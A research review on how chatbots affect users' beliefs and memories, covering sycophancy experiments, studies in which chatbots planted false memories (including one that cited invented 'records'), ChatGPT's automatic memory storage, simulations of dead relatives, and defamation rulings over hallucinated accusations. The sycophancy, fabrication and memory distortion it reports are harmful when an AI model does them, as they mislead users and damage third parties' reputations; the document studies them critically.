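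Critical replies could be unfair too. In the Christmas story, the sister-in-law is not close to her own family, so they did not know about the miscarriage. The critical reply told the story's writer that such insensitivity was probably why the sister-in-law "may not feel particularly close to your family". Nothing in the story supports this, and GPT-4o seems to have mixed up the two families. The researchers did not ask whether anyone believed this claim about the sister-in-law, or what participants thought of the other person in general. Their closest measure is willingness to apologise.

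Someone in a real conflict can check a chatbot's account by asking the other person. But an apology is a common way to start that conversation, and people who had talked to the chatbot that agreed with them were less inclined to apologise.

Stored memories might make such replies more common, as they did in Bensal and colleagues' moral dilemmas, but Cheng and colleagues' chatbots had no memory of earlier sessions.

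### The same verdict in a friendlier voice

In the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied the wording by having GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the casual, intimate tone of a close friend. The table compares each kind of reply with the plain, critical one, using estimates from the earlier version of the study.

| Reply | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair | Performance trust | Moral trust |
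|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, critical | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.16 | +0.41 |
| Plain, agreeing | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
| Friendly, agreeing | +2.15 | −1.43 | +0.25 | +0.39 |

Friendliness had no detectable effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Among those who read criticism, the 95% interval for its effect on feeling right was −0.16 to 0.47, which excludes an effect as large as that of agreement. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's tone is unlikely to protect users from sycophancy.

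Tone did affect moral trust. Agreement earned 0.61 points more than criticism when replies were plain, but about the same when they were friendly (0.39 against 0.41). This fits Sun and Wang's finding that agreeing with users made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic. It also suggests that a chatbot can tell people they are wrong without losing their moral trust, if it does so kindly. However, the friendly replies differed from the plain ones in more than tone. The friendly criticism of the Christmas announcement left out the claim about the sister-in-law's feelings towards the family and added that the author probably meant no harm.

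In another experiment, 801 people read a plain reply written by AI, but the researchers told half of them that a person had written it. That half gave the writer 1.09 points more moral trust, but the label had no detectable effect on how right participants felt.

Agreement had a larger effect on participants who rated the adviser as more objective. This is broadly consistent with the machine heuristic, but participants gave the rating after reading the reply, so a welcome verdict may have made the adviser seem objective.

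### How a suggestion becomes a recollection

A chatbot can also change what a user remembers. Psychologists use the term "misinformation effect" for cases where information received after an event distorts a person's memory of it. *Face/Off*, a paper on deepfake films, describes the classic demonstration. People watched a film of a car accident and then estimated the cars' speed. Those whose question used the word "smashed" gave higher estimates than those whose question used "hit", and were more likely to report broken glass, although the film showed none.

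The source-monitoring framework explains such errors by treating remembering as a kind of inference. When an image comes to mind, a person has to work out where it came from, and may conclude that they saw something they only heard about or imagined.

Suppose robbers arrive at a shop on foot, and an interviewer later asks a witness whether there was a security camera in front of the shop where they dropped off the car. To answer, the witness pictures the street, and the picture now includes a car. Because the question is about the camera, she has little reason to dispute the car. When someone later asks how the robbers arrived, the car comes to mind easily, and she may believe she saw it. Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist who established much of this research, told The Atlantic in *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of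 the most powerful ways to manipulate memory.

### A chatbot interviews witnesses

The question about the camera comes from an experiment that Loftus helped to run, reported in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Everyone then played a short game of Pac-Man. The control group had no interview after the game, while the other participants answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One group answered in an online form, and another answered a scripted chatbot that only asked the next question. A third group answered a chatbot running on a large language model, which the researchers instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. They introduced both chatbots as police chatbots.

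When a participant said yes to the question about the camera, the third chatbot called the answer correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail. Participants later answered questions about what they had seen, and again after a week. The table shows how often they accepted the five false details as real.

| Condition | False memories, same day | False memories, a week later | Confidence in them, same day |
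|---|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% | 0.48 |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% | 0.84 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 0.81 |
| Chatbot with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% | 1.02 |

The percentages are shares of answers, not of people. The average participant in the last group had 1.82 false memories out of a possible five.

The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the difference in false memories between them (p = .040) comes from the feedback. The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the form (p = .594), so a chat window alone made no clear difference. But the feedback combined agreement, praise and repetition of the false detail, and repetition is known to strengthen false memories even without praise.

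Chan and colleagues regard sycophancy as a critical factor in participants' confidence, but in one of their own examples the chatbot contradicted a participant and persuaded them with evidence that did not exist. The participant correctly doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it.

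Participants were less confident in their false memories than in their true ones. Confidence in true memories was about 2.2 in every group, with no significant difference between groups. After a week, the group that had received feedback was still more confident in its false memories (1.12) than the control group (0.68) or the scripted-chatbot group (0.79).

The false memories also lasted the week, but the gap between the feedback and control groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 because the control group formed more false memories. The researchers think people confused the film with later suggestions or their own imagination. The first questionnaire may have contributed, since it asked everyone about details such as the tattoo.

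How trustworthy or empathetic participants found the AI did not predict how many false memories they formed. With 17 predictors and 200 people, the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people have to like or trust a chatbot before it can alter their memories.

The MIT Media Lab, where most of the team worked, says this and two related studies show that AI systems have "an unprecedented capacity" to distort memory. The witness experiment can't support that claim, because no human interviewer gave the same feedback. People can also plant false memories. In a replication of a well-known experiment, which Chan and colleagues cite, 35% of participants came to report a false memory of getting lost in a shopping mall as a child.

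Ordinary chatbots don't usually question users with prepared falsehoods, but a false detail could also come from a hallucination or from the user. If Tom misremembers which evening his colleague Roe was alone with the till, a sycophantic chatbot might confirm the mistake and elaborate on it. This would be worse than an ordinary false belief about Roe, which Tom could test against what he remembers seeing. That test is useless if the conversation has changed his memory. The same applies if a chatbot that simulates a dead grandparent changes a grandchild's memories of them.

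### Misleading conversation and misleading text

In a second experiment, the same research group compared a misleading chatbot with a misleading text (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025, *Slip Through the Chat*). All 180 participants read an article. One group did nothing more with it, two groups read either an honest or a misleading AI-written summary, and two discussed the article with either an honest or a misleading chatbot.

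Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in the United Kingdom. The researchers used GPT-4o and, in the misleading conditions, had it mix false points with true ones. Participants then said whether each of 15 points, ten real and five false, had appeared in the article.

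People who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest real ones. The abstract says that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but according to Hedrih that increase was small enough to be due to chance. Either way, the false points distorted people's memories more in a conversation than in a summary. This seems to conflict with the witness experiment, where a scripted chatbot was not clearly worse than a form. But that chatbot only asked questions, whereas GPT-4o could respond to what people said and may have repeated the false points more often than the summary did.

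Talking to the misleading chatbot also made people less confident in what they correctly remembered from the article, whereas the police chatbot did not change confidence in true memories. The second experiment had only 36 people in each condition, 12 for each article, so it is weak evidence about small effects. It also tested memory for what an article said, and a participant could wrongly remember reading a claim about Thai politics without believing it.

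### Predictions about oneself

Although people have more evidence about themselves than about anyone else, some statements about them are too vague for them to reject. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, which he had taken largely from an astrology book, but told them that each sketch was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy 4.26 out of 5. People's tendency to accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves is called the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

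The mistake is to treat a description that fits as evidence that its source knows the person. Suppose a chatbot tells Tom that he is loyal but sometimes feels taken for granted, and that 90% of people would say the same of themselves. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(the description fits if the chatbot knows Tom) ÷ P(it fits if the chatbot is guessing) = 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.1

A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence at all, so Tom has learned almost nothing. A detail that fits only one user in a hundred would give a ratio of 100, unless Tom had told the chatbot about it himself. A vague judgement of his character may seem just as well founded when it appears next to a detail like that.

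*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people believed invented predictions about themselves. The 238 participants filled in sham astrology and personality assessments and played an investment game. Each then received predictions about their own investing, supposedly from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. The predictions were favourable for half of the participants and unfavourable for the rest. Participants rated how valid, reliable, useful and personalised each prediction seemed.

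According to Lee and colleagues' statistical model, a woman with a bachelor's degree would rate a positive AI prediction 5.10 out of 7 for validity. The astrological prediction scored 0.66 points lower, and the personality psychology prediction scored about the same as the AI's. Ratings for personalisation were 0.23 points higher than for validity, although the predictions were fictitious. The researchers suggest the Barnum effect as one explanation, but they can't confirm it because they did not compare vague predictions with specific ones.

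The researchers conclude that people generally found the predictions convincing. However, participants believed predictions that they would invest well but were undecided when told that they would not. They rated the unfavourable predictions 1.19 points lower for validity, at 3.91, just below the middle of the scale. The drop was similar for all three sources, so the preference for good news is not peculiar to AI. Like the quarrel experiments, this suggests that people more readily accept a statement about themselves when it is flattering.

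Participants who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI's. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that people approach AI somewhat superstitiously. But the same participants rated all three predictions on the same scales, so it could also mean that some people give high ratings to everything. The link with paranormal belief is better evidence of superstition, since the researchers measured that belief separately. Each extra point on the paranormal belief scale went with a 0.02-point rise in the perceived validity of AI predictions, or 1.6 points between the lowest scorer (15) and the highest (95). More analytic thinkers were not detectably less likely to believe the AI's predictions.

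### False claims about a named person

The table shows how far each experiment is from the case of Tom and Roe.

| Experiment | Model | Memory or persona varied | What participants could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined conflicts | GPT-4o | Friendly or plain wording | Only the story they had read |
| Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts | GPT-4o | Neither | Their own recollection and, later, the other person's account |
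| Chan and colleagues, robbery | A large language model, for the chatbot with feedback | Neither; both chatbots had a police persona | Their memory of the video |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, articles | GPT-4o | Neither | Their memory of the article |
| Lee and colleagues, investing | None; the predictions were invented | Neither | Their past behaviour, but not the predicted results |

None of the studies reviewed here combines memory or a persona with false claims about a named third party. The comparison of friendly and plain replies about the Christmas announcement comes closest to doing so for persona, but the sister-in-law is unnamed and the researchers did not measure what readers believed about her.

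*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) comes closest to testing false claims about people, since many conspiracy theories accuse particular people. In its four studies, participants described a theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued either for or against it. The researchers measured belief before and after the conversation, as a test of false accusations would need to. They did not set out to compare the effects of the model's manner or memory.

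Ethics may partly explain the gap. After the conspiracy studies, participants had a second conversation in which the model corrected every false claim it had made. This remedy is reasonable for claims about public events, but a participant who heard a false accusation against a real colleague might still suspect him after the correction. Researchers could avoid this by inventing a colleague, introducing him in one session and having the chatbot make a false statement about him in the next. They could randomly vary whether the chatbot remembers the first session and how warmly it speaks.

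## Interviews, surveys and records of stored memories

In the experiments, participants were new to their chatbot and researchers decided what it remembered. In ordinary use, ChatGPT saves most of its memories of a user without being asked, and most of them match what the user typed. Users tend to think its memory is accurate, though many have little idea how it works. One woman who talked to a simulation of her dead grandmother could not tell whether it had invented a detail or she had forgotten it.

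### What ChatGPT saved

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* analyses the chat logs of 80 ChatGPT users. The users obtained their logs from OpenAI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and gave them to the researchers. ChatGPT calls a separate tool whenever it saves a memory, so the researchers could find each call in the logs and trace it to the user's message. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the users. These figures cover only ChatGPT's older saved memories, not the synthesis of past chats that it also writes in the background.

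The researchers then searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request, so they counted the other 96% as automatic. The search may have missed some requests, because the trigger words listed in the paper are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Even if it missed half the requests, more than 90% of entries would still be automatic. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 95% of 7,051 memory updates.

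OpenAI's help page told users in early 2026 that they were in control of what ChatGPT remembered. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* argues that the figures contradict this, but OpenAI also says ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. Users can read and delete their entries, so they have some control, but only over entries they know about.

GPT-4o classified 52% of the 2,050 entries as describing someone's mental state, which *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* calls psychological information. Most of these entries are less intimate than that term suggests, since 73% of them recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences, while 14% recorded an emotion and 11% a belief. The psychological entries include a note that a user fears failure in big career decisions and a note that a user did not know what a Gantt chart was. Two of the researchers classified a sample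 by hand, and their labels matched GPT-4o's 93% of the time on average.

GPT-4o found health information in the stored memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. The researchers propose a tool, Attribution Shield, to help users avoid such entries. None of the published categories separates entries about the user from entries about other people, so the analysis can't show how often ChatGPT stores claims about others, such as Tom's suspicion that his colleague Roe took the petty cash.

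### How faithful the entries are

According to the paper's abstract, 84% of memories are "directly grounded in user context". This figure comes from a count of shared words:

exact match rate = words in the entry that also appear in the comparison text ÷ all words in the entry

The average rate was 84%. The remaining 16% is a share of words, not entries. These words may be harmless, such as "is exploring" in a note about a user's interest in Schopenhauer, or they may be the part that ChatGPT made up.

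The rate also depends on which text the entries are compared with. It was 47% when each entry was compared only with the message that triggered it. It rose to 63% with the user's earlier messages from the same conversation, to 70% with memories saved during that conversation, and to 84% with memories from past conversations. Many entries begin with "User", a word that people rarely type about themselves but that appears in earlier entries. A more serious problem is that a false entry could make a later one that repeats it look well grounded.

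GPT-4o's ratings of whether each entry followed from the user's history are more informative.

| Rating | Share of entries | Example of a message and the resulting entry |
|---|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% | Asks for help with questions for a job interview; "is preparing for a job interview" |
| Logically inferred | 14% | Asks for cheap meals that give more energy; wants to improve his energy by changing his diet |
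| Weakly supported | 5% | Asks for bands like Nirvana; likes Nirvana |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | Asks for a cover letter and uploads a file; the user's name |

The shares are based on each user's history, while some example ratings are based on a single message. Two researchers rated 50 entries and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

Some of the unsupported entries were probably true, since GPT-4o could not see uploaded files and the name in the last example may well have come from one. But some of the inferences may be false, as a person might ask for bands like Nirvana because a friend likes them. The 65 people had an average of about 32 entries each, with about three weakly supported or unsupported. Liu and Zhao's claim-by-claim audit of other entries found that a larger share, about a fifth, went beyond the evidence.

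All these checks compare an entry with what someone typed, not with the facts. If Tom had typed that Roe was a thief, an entry recording that Roe was a thief would get the top rating.

The donors may also differ from other users. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Almost three quarters were men, two thirds were under 35, and nearly all lived in the United States or Europe. People who confide most in a chatbot may be the least willing to share their logs. If so, the typical memory store holds more emotions and more complaints about other people than the donors' stores do. It is harder to guess whether the typical store is more or less faithful.

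### What users think the memory is like

*AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 ChatGPT users. Participants described ChatGPT's memory, compared with human memory, as unforgetting, detailed, accurate and free of emotion. This resembles the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines perform better than people. But participants also thought that memory helped to build a relationship, whether it was a person or ChatGPT that remembered. Memory could therefore make a chatbot seem more like both a reliable record and a companion.

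The coded records partly support participants' belief that the stored memories are accurate. About nine in ten entries repeated what the user had said, paraphrased it or followed logically from it, which is probably better than most people's recall of a conversation from several months ago. But the records are less detailed than participants supposed. Even in conversations that led to at least one entry, ChatGPT saved only about one memory for every eleven messages. Nobody has asked users how confident they are in their own stored entries and then checked those entries, so it is unknown whether users trust the faithful ones more than the others.

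Most of the people Chen and colleagues interviewed were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT had stored about them. This may not have made them doubt the accuracy of the stored information, since a correct note can be unsettling too.

Many users have only a vague idea of what a chatbot's memory is. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27 and mostly students. Some thought the memory lasted for only one conversation, and some thought their chats became part of the model's training data. A few, often with technical experience, thought the chatbot picked out and summarised important points, which is close to how ChatGPT's saved memories work. Others said they did not know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

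Zhang and colleagues were studying privacy, but these ideas could also affect what users believe. Suppose Tom's chatbot mentions concerns about missing cash. If Tom thinks the chatbot forgets everything when he closes the window, the concerns must seem to come from somebody else. If he thinks it is trained on everyone's chats, he may suppose that other people at the shop have complained about Roe too. He is likely to recognise his own suspicion only if he knows that the chatbot keeps notes on him. The chatbot may not make this clear, since one participant noted that ChatGPT announces when it updates its memory but does not show which memories it used for an answer.

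Some participants had noticed errors. One said that the chatbot linked answers to the wrong questions, and that old questions about combustion turned up in unrelated coursework. Another gave up on a conversation because the chatbot kept rewriting code to fit the first request. So not everyone shares the belief in accuracy that Chen and colleagues found. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants often confused persistent memory with the text of the current conversation. The trouble with the code, for example, may not have involved stored memories.

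### Does personalisation cause trust?

In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues surveyed 1,343 people in the United States and six European countries who had used chatbots for emotional support. Participants answered a single questionnaire in November 2025, rating how far they agreed with statements about the chatbot. The researchers combined the answers into scores for trust, personalisation, privacy and other qualities. They merged the questions about empathy and about seeming human into one "humanlikeness" score because the two sets turned out to measure much the same thing.

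They then fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked equations in which researchers specify beforehand which variables influence which. In their model, personalisation, privacy, humanlikeness and perceived bias all influence trust. They conclude that the first three "drive" trust and that perceived bias degrades it.

Trust and personalisation were closely related. A statistic that estimates the correlation between two attitudes, after allowing for imprecise questions, came to .75. But a correlation is the same in both directions. If both scores are on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, each of these explanations predicts a correlation of about .75:

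- trust = 0.75 × personalisation + other causes
- personalisation = 0.75 × trust + other causes
- trust = 0.87 × liking for chatbots + other causes, and personalisation = 0.87 × liking for chatbots + other causes

In the last case, neither score affects the other, and the correlation comes from multiplying 0.87 by 0.87.

All three explanations are plausible. A chatbot that remembers a user's divorce may win her trust. A user who already trusts a chatbot may tell it more, giving it more information to use. And someone who likes chatbots may rate them highly on everything. The survey offers slight evidence for this last explanation, because every pair of scores was strongly correlated, with coefficients from .61 to .82.

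Amat-Lefort and colleagues describe their survey as cross-sectional, meaning that it measured everything at one time. A structural equation model can adjust for other variables in the questionnaire, but its causal arrows remain assumptions. They report that their measurement model fits the data well, which shows that the questions group together as expected but provides no evidence about which attitude came first.

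Experiments give some reason to doubt that the influence runs only from personalisation to trust. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, a friendlier manner made chatbots without memory seem more personalised. The five-day trial at Google DeepMind found no detectable effect of memory on how competent the chatbot seemed. Neither trial measured trust in emotional support, so the survey's explanation could still be right for that use.

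The survey also found that, among more educated and better-off people, those who trusted chatbots more used them more often. Among older people and those of lower socioeconomic status, use was related to practical benefits, such as constant availability, but not to trust. A questionnaire about trust could therefore miss people who depend heavily on a chatbot. However, people can use a chatbot often without believing a particular statement it makes, and the survey did not test whether anyone believed one.

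### Simulations of dead relatives

A simulation of a dead relative combines a persona with a memory, and users often supply the material for both. Li and Lan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, interviewed 26 people in China for *Remember You*. All had talked to such a simulation for at least a month, and half for seven months or more. Thirteen had simulated a grandparent and seven a parent. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. They typically gave it memories of the person and phrases the person often used, and some added voice recordings.

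Users shaped what the simulation could tell them by choosing what to enter. One woman told it about her grandmother's illnesses and youthful regrets but left out family secrets. Another corrected the chatbot when it did not talk like her father. She also said she would gradually forget his stern and stubborn side because she didn't want him to become like that. A chatbot given only kind stories will repeat them, and Li and Lan think this repetition strengthens some memories at the expense of others.

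Users reacted to errors in opposite ways. When a chatbot simulating his uncle forgot things, one user reasoned that this was normal at his uncle's age, so the technical failure seemed in character. Other users became more wary after a mistake because it reminded them that they were talking to a machine.

Users did not always have to believe a simulation was real to find it comforting. One woman felt guilty for having thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Talking to the simulation felt as though her grandmother was forgiving her, which helped even though she knew it was not real.

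In the case that comes closest to a false memory, a woman showed an old photograph to a chatbot simulating her grandmother. The chatbot replied that the day had been windy and that, as a girl, she had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not remember this, and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up.

It is much more likely that the chatbot invented the story. It had only the photograph and whatever she had entered, so it had no information about the scarf unless she had once typed the story herself. But a user needs some knowledge of how the system works to see this, and after months of hearing her grandmother's phrases, she may simply think that a scolding about a scarf sounds like her grandmother.

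A smaller study suggests that people judge such simulations more by how they speak than by whether their facts are right. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 people try one version that spoke as the dead person and another that spoke about them in the third person. Participants preferred the first-person version for its immediacy, though they worried about relying on it too much. They often addressed the third-person version as if it were the relative, so using the third person did not reliably prevent the confusion. The researchers' university, the University of Colorado Boulder, reports that participants seemed willing to overlook occasional invented facts but cringed when the simulation used the wrong term of endearment. They could recognise a wrong pet name at once, but might have to phone a relative to disprove an invented trip to the beach.

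### Mnemonic distortion

Helena Ward, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, uses the term "mnemonic distortion" for the harm that a simulation of a dead person can cause when its false statements about that person become part of the user's memory. The user's idea of the person then comes partly from the simulation, and at worst the false material replaces real memories. *Philosophy & Technology* published Ward's paper in November 2026, and SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes it.

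Ward's explanation is that a simulation uses the same voice whether it is repeating what the dead person wrote, extending their known opinions or inventing something. She compares this to reading a biography of an author one knows well. Because the familiar parts are right, the reader also accepts the new parts, and nothing on the page shows which of those are false. She adds that users tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models, that they credit a responsive source with more ability than a static one, and that grief can impair judgement.

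Ward argues that mourners who want closeness from a simulation, not information, get information anyway. A daughter who asks her simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought, whereas a photograph of him would give her no new claims. Ward accepts that human memory is unreliable even without machines, and that hearing a sister's version of a family holiday can also change one's own memory of it. But she claims that simulations carry a distinctive risk, because the user did not write the false detail and cannot easily check it. She also says the risk depends on how companies design the simulations.

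The Fudan interviews only partly fit this account. The woman with the photograph doubted the scarf, so it had not become a settled memory by the time she spoke to the researchers. The softened picture of the stern father started with his daughter's own wishes, so it falls outside Ward's definition, which covers only material that originates in the simulation. The robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues is better evidence that a conversation can plant a false detail. But its participants had watched a short film once, while a grandchild can check an invented detail against years of memories.

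Interviews are also a poor way to detect mnemonic distortion. If the distortion had fully succeeded, the user would describe the false detail as an ordinary memory, and the interviewer would have no reason to question it. Interviews can also suggest distortion where there was none. Li and Lan planned to ask participants whether the conversations had subtly influenced their memories, which could lead them to suspect an influence they had not noticed before. Li and Lan also recruited people on social media, where users discuss digital mourning, and acknowledge that this may have favoured people open to new technology.

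### Months of use without a comparison group

Two of the mourners had used their simulations for two years, while the longest experiment on memory lasted four weeks. Over years of use, people choose what to tell the chatbot, correct it, make excuses for it and return to it when they are upset. A short experiment would reveal little of this. Users also have real relationships with the people the chatbot discusses, so a false statement about a father or a colleague can change how they treat or remember that person.

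But none of these studies compared similar people with and without a chatbot's memory or a friendly persona. A daughter's view of her father might have softened in the year after his death whether or not she talked to a simulation of him. The researchers also had no independent account of the people the chatbots described.

Researchers could ask mourners to write down what they remember of a relative before they first use a simulation, and collect separate accounts from family members who will not use it. They could then randomly assign some of the mourners to start at once and others to wait six months. If the first group later recalled details that appear only in the chat logs, that would be direct evidence that the simulation had distorted their memories.

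## Court cases about what readers take chatbot statements to mean

Before deciding whether a chatbot defamed someone, a court must decide what a reader would take the chatbot's words to mean. Judges have mostly done this without experiments or surveys. A judge in Georgia held that a sceptical journalist could not have taken an invented accusation as fact. A court in Munich held that readers of Google's AI summaries normally have no reason to check them. A judge in Delaware has postponed the question until the parties have gathered evidence.

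### The reasonable-reader test

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation and is communicated to at least one person other than its subject. Jokes and obvious fiction don't count, because readers don't take them as claims of fact. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) gives the example of the preacher Jerry Falwell, who sued *Hustler* magazine over a parody advertisement that described him having sex with his mother in an outhouse. He lost his libel claim because the jury concluded that no reasonable reader would think the parody described real events.

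Readers differ, so courts ask how a hypothetical reasonable reader would understand a statement. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) sets out Georgia's version of this test. A reader must reasonably be able to understand the statement as describing actual facts about the person suing, or actual events that person took part in.

A reader can understand a statement as a factual claim without believing it. For example, a user could read in a chatbot's answer that an employer had dismissed someone for stealing, take this as a factual claim, and still doubt it. A hallucination is usually worded like an ordinary report, unlike a parody, which makes no factual claim. Courts therefore face the difficult question of whether a plain assertion can stop counting as a factual claim because the reader knows that chatbots make things up.

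### Walters v. OpenAI

Frederick Riehl edits AmmoLand, a gun-rights website. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* says that on 3 May 2023 he asked ChatGPT to summarise a press release and a legal complaint from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group that was suing Washington State's attorney general. ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, but produced a summary after further requests. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) quotes the summary, which described a complaint against Mark Walters, "who is accused of defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters, a radio host, had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

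Riehl had unusually good reasons to doubt the accusation. He sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its media spokesmen. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that Riehl knew his version of ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff before the lawsuit. He had already seen made-up answers from ChatGPT and OpenAI's warnings about mistakes. AEI notes that ChatGPT also told him during the conversation that it could not access the internet and had no information about the period in question. He established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

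Walters sued OpenAI. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, according to a later filing in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), so both sides went on to gather evidence. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, each of which was enough to defeat the claim:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have concluded that the output stated actual facts about Walters.
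- **Fault.** Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and he had not done that either.
- **Damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had not requested a retraction, which he needed to do before seeking punitive damages.

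On fault, Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the program would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however much care it had taken. Walters also argued, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, that a company which keeps telling users its statements are unreliable must know that it is circulating falsehoods. But knowing that some answers will be wrong is different from knowing that a particular answer is wrong, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about this one.

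### One reader or readers in general

Cason's first ground contains two separate findings. One is that Riehl himself did not believe the accusation. The other concerns a hypothetical reader in Riehl's position, who has seen the same warnings and knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Neither finding covers ChatGPT users in general. Someone with no link to the foundation who asked whether Walters had ever been accused of embezzlement would have had far fewer reasons to doubt the answer.

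Cason also reasoned that a user like Riehl would not have believed that the output stated actual facts "without attempting to verify it". This goes further than her finding about Riehl's own belief. If reasonable users always check, they will discover the error before they believe it, so a chatbot could hardly ever defame anyone to a reader who had seen a warning. According to Eric Goldman's blog, lawsuits of this kind are pointless if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. But Cason relied on Riehl's experience, the cutoff date and ChatGPT's own statements about what it could not do, as well as the warnings, so her ruling doesn't settle whether a general warning would have been enough by itself.

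An article on Inforrm, a media law blog, makes a similar point a year after the decision. It notes that the court did not establish a general "reasonable AI user" test, and that it may become harder to assume that users are sceptical as people come to trust AI more. If so, improving a chatbot could increase its maker's liability for each remaining mistake, because users would have better reason to believe what they read.

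### Google's argument in Munich

A year after *Walters*, the Munich Regional Court considered readers of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes at the top of some search results (LG München I, 2026, judgment of 28 May). The claimants were a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. When someone entered the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for a scam. The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described dubious practices, including subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The AI had confused the publishers with other companies. The leading source it listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

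Google argued that sensible users know they should not trust AI blindly and that they can check an overview by following its links. It said users could therefore see that Google was passing on other people's information without taking responsibility for it. The court rejected this argument for three main reasons.

The overview's claim connecting the publishers with the dubious companies was new, since none of the linked pages made that connection. The court attributed the claim to Google because Google provides the AI and controls its algorithms.

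The court also held that people who make a false statement don't usually escape liability just because a reader could have disproved it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to short teasers on websites and to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The overview was likewise complete in itself. It contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users normally had no reason to check it. They had to click on three dots to open a box with more information about the source.

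Finally, the court pointed out that Google's argument undermined its own case for the feature, because overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if everyone treated them as unreliable and opened every link. This is a strong objection to any company that advertises quick answers and then relies in court on users checking them.

The court cited earlier judgments, rather than research on users, to support its account of readers, although some research fits that account. Most participants in Degachi and colleagues' experiment opened none of the chatbot's links, but many in Yazan and colleagues' experiment looked at other web pages for all six questions. Neither experiment tested Google's overviews, but the results suggest that readers vary too much for one imaginary reader to represent them well.

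*Walters* and the Munich judgment conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Riehl had received repeated warnings, and ChatGPT had told him that it lacked the information he wanted, whereas the Munich court found no sign of unreliability in the overview. The courts do differ in that Cason expected a reader like Riehl to check before believing, while the Munich court held that the chance to check does not excuse the statement.

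The Munich order is interim. The court issued it in expedited proceedings, relying partly on a sworn statement that the publishers had no connection with the other companies. The order protects companies, not people, although the court drew on the same principles that German law applies to a person's reputation. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that Google was set to appeal. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* quotes the company as saying the case concerns "specific and narrow errors". No ruling on an appeal appears to have followed.

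### Other German rulings

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached nearly the opposite view of what users understand. LG Berlin II (2026) was a trademark case about AI-written search results for imitation perfumes. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court held that users recognise such results as summaries of other people's web pages, so it did not treat them as Google's own commercial statements. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* describes the contradiction as a sign that the question of liability is still wide open. A court might reasonably treat a trademark dispute differently from an accusation of fraud, but the two courts also disagreed about how an ordinary user reads the same product.

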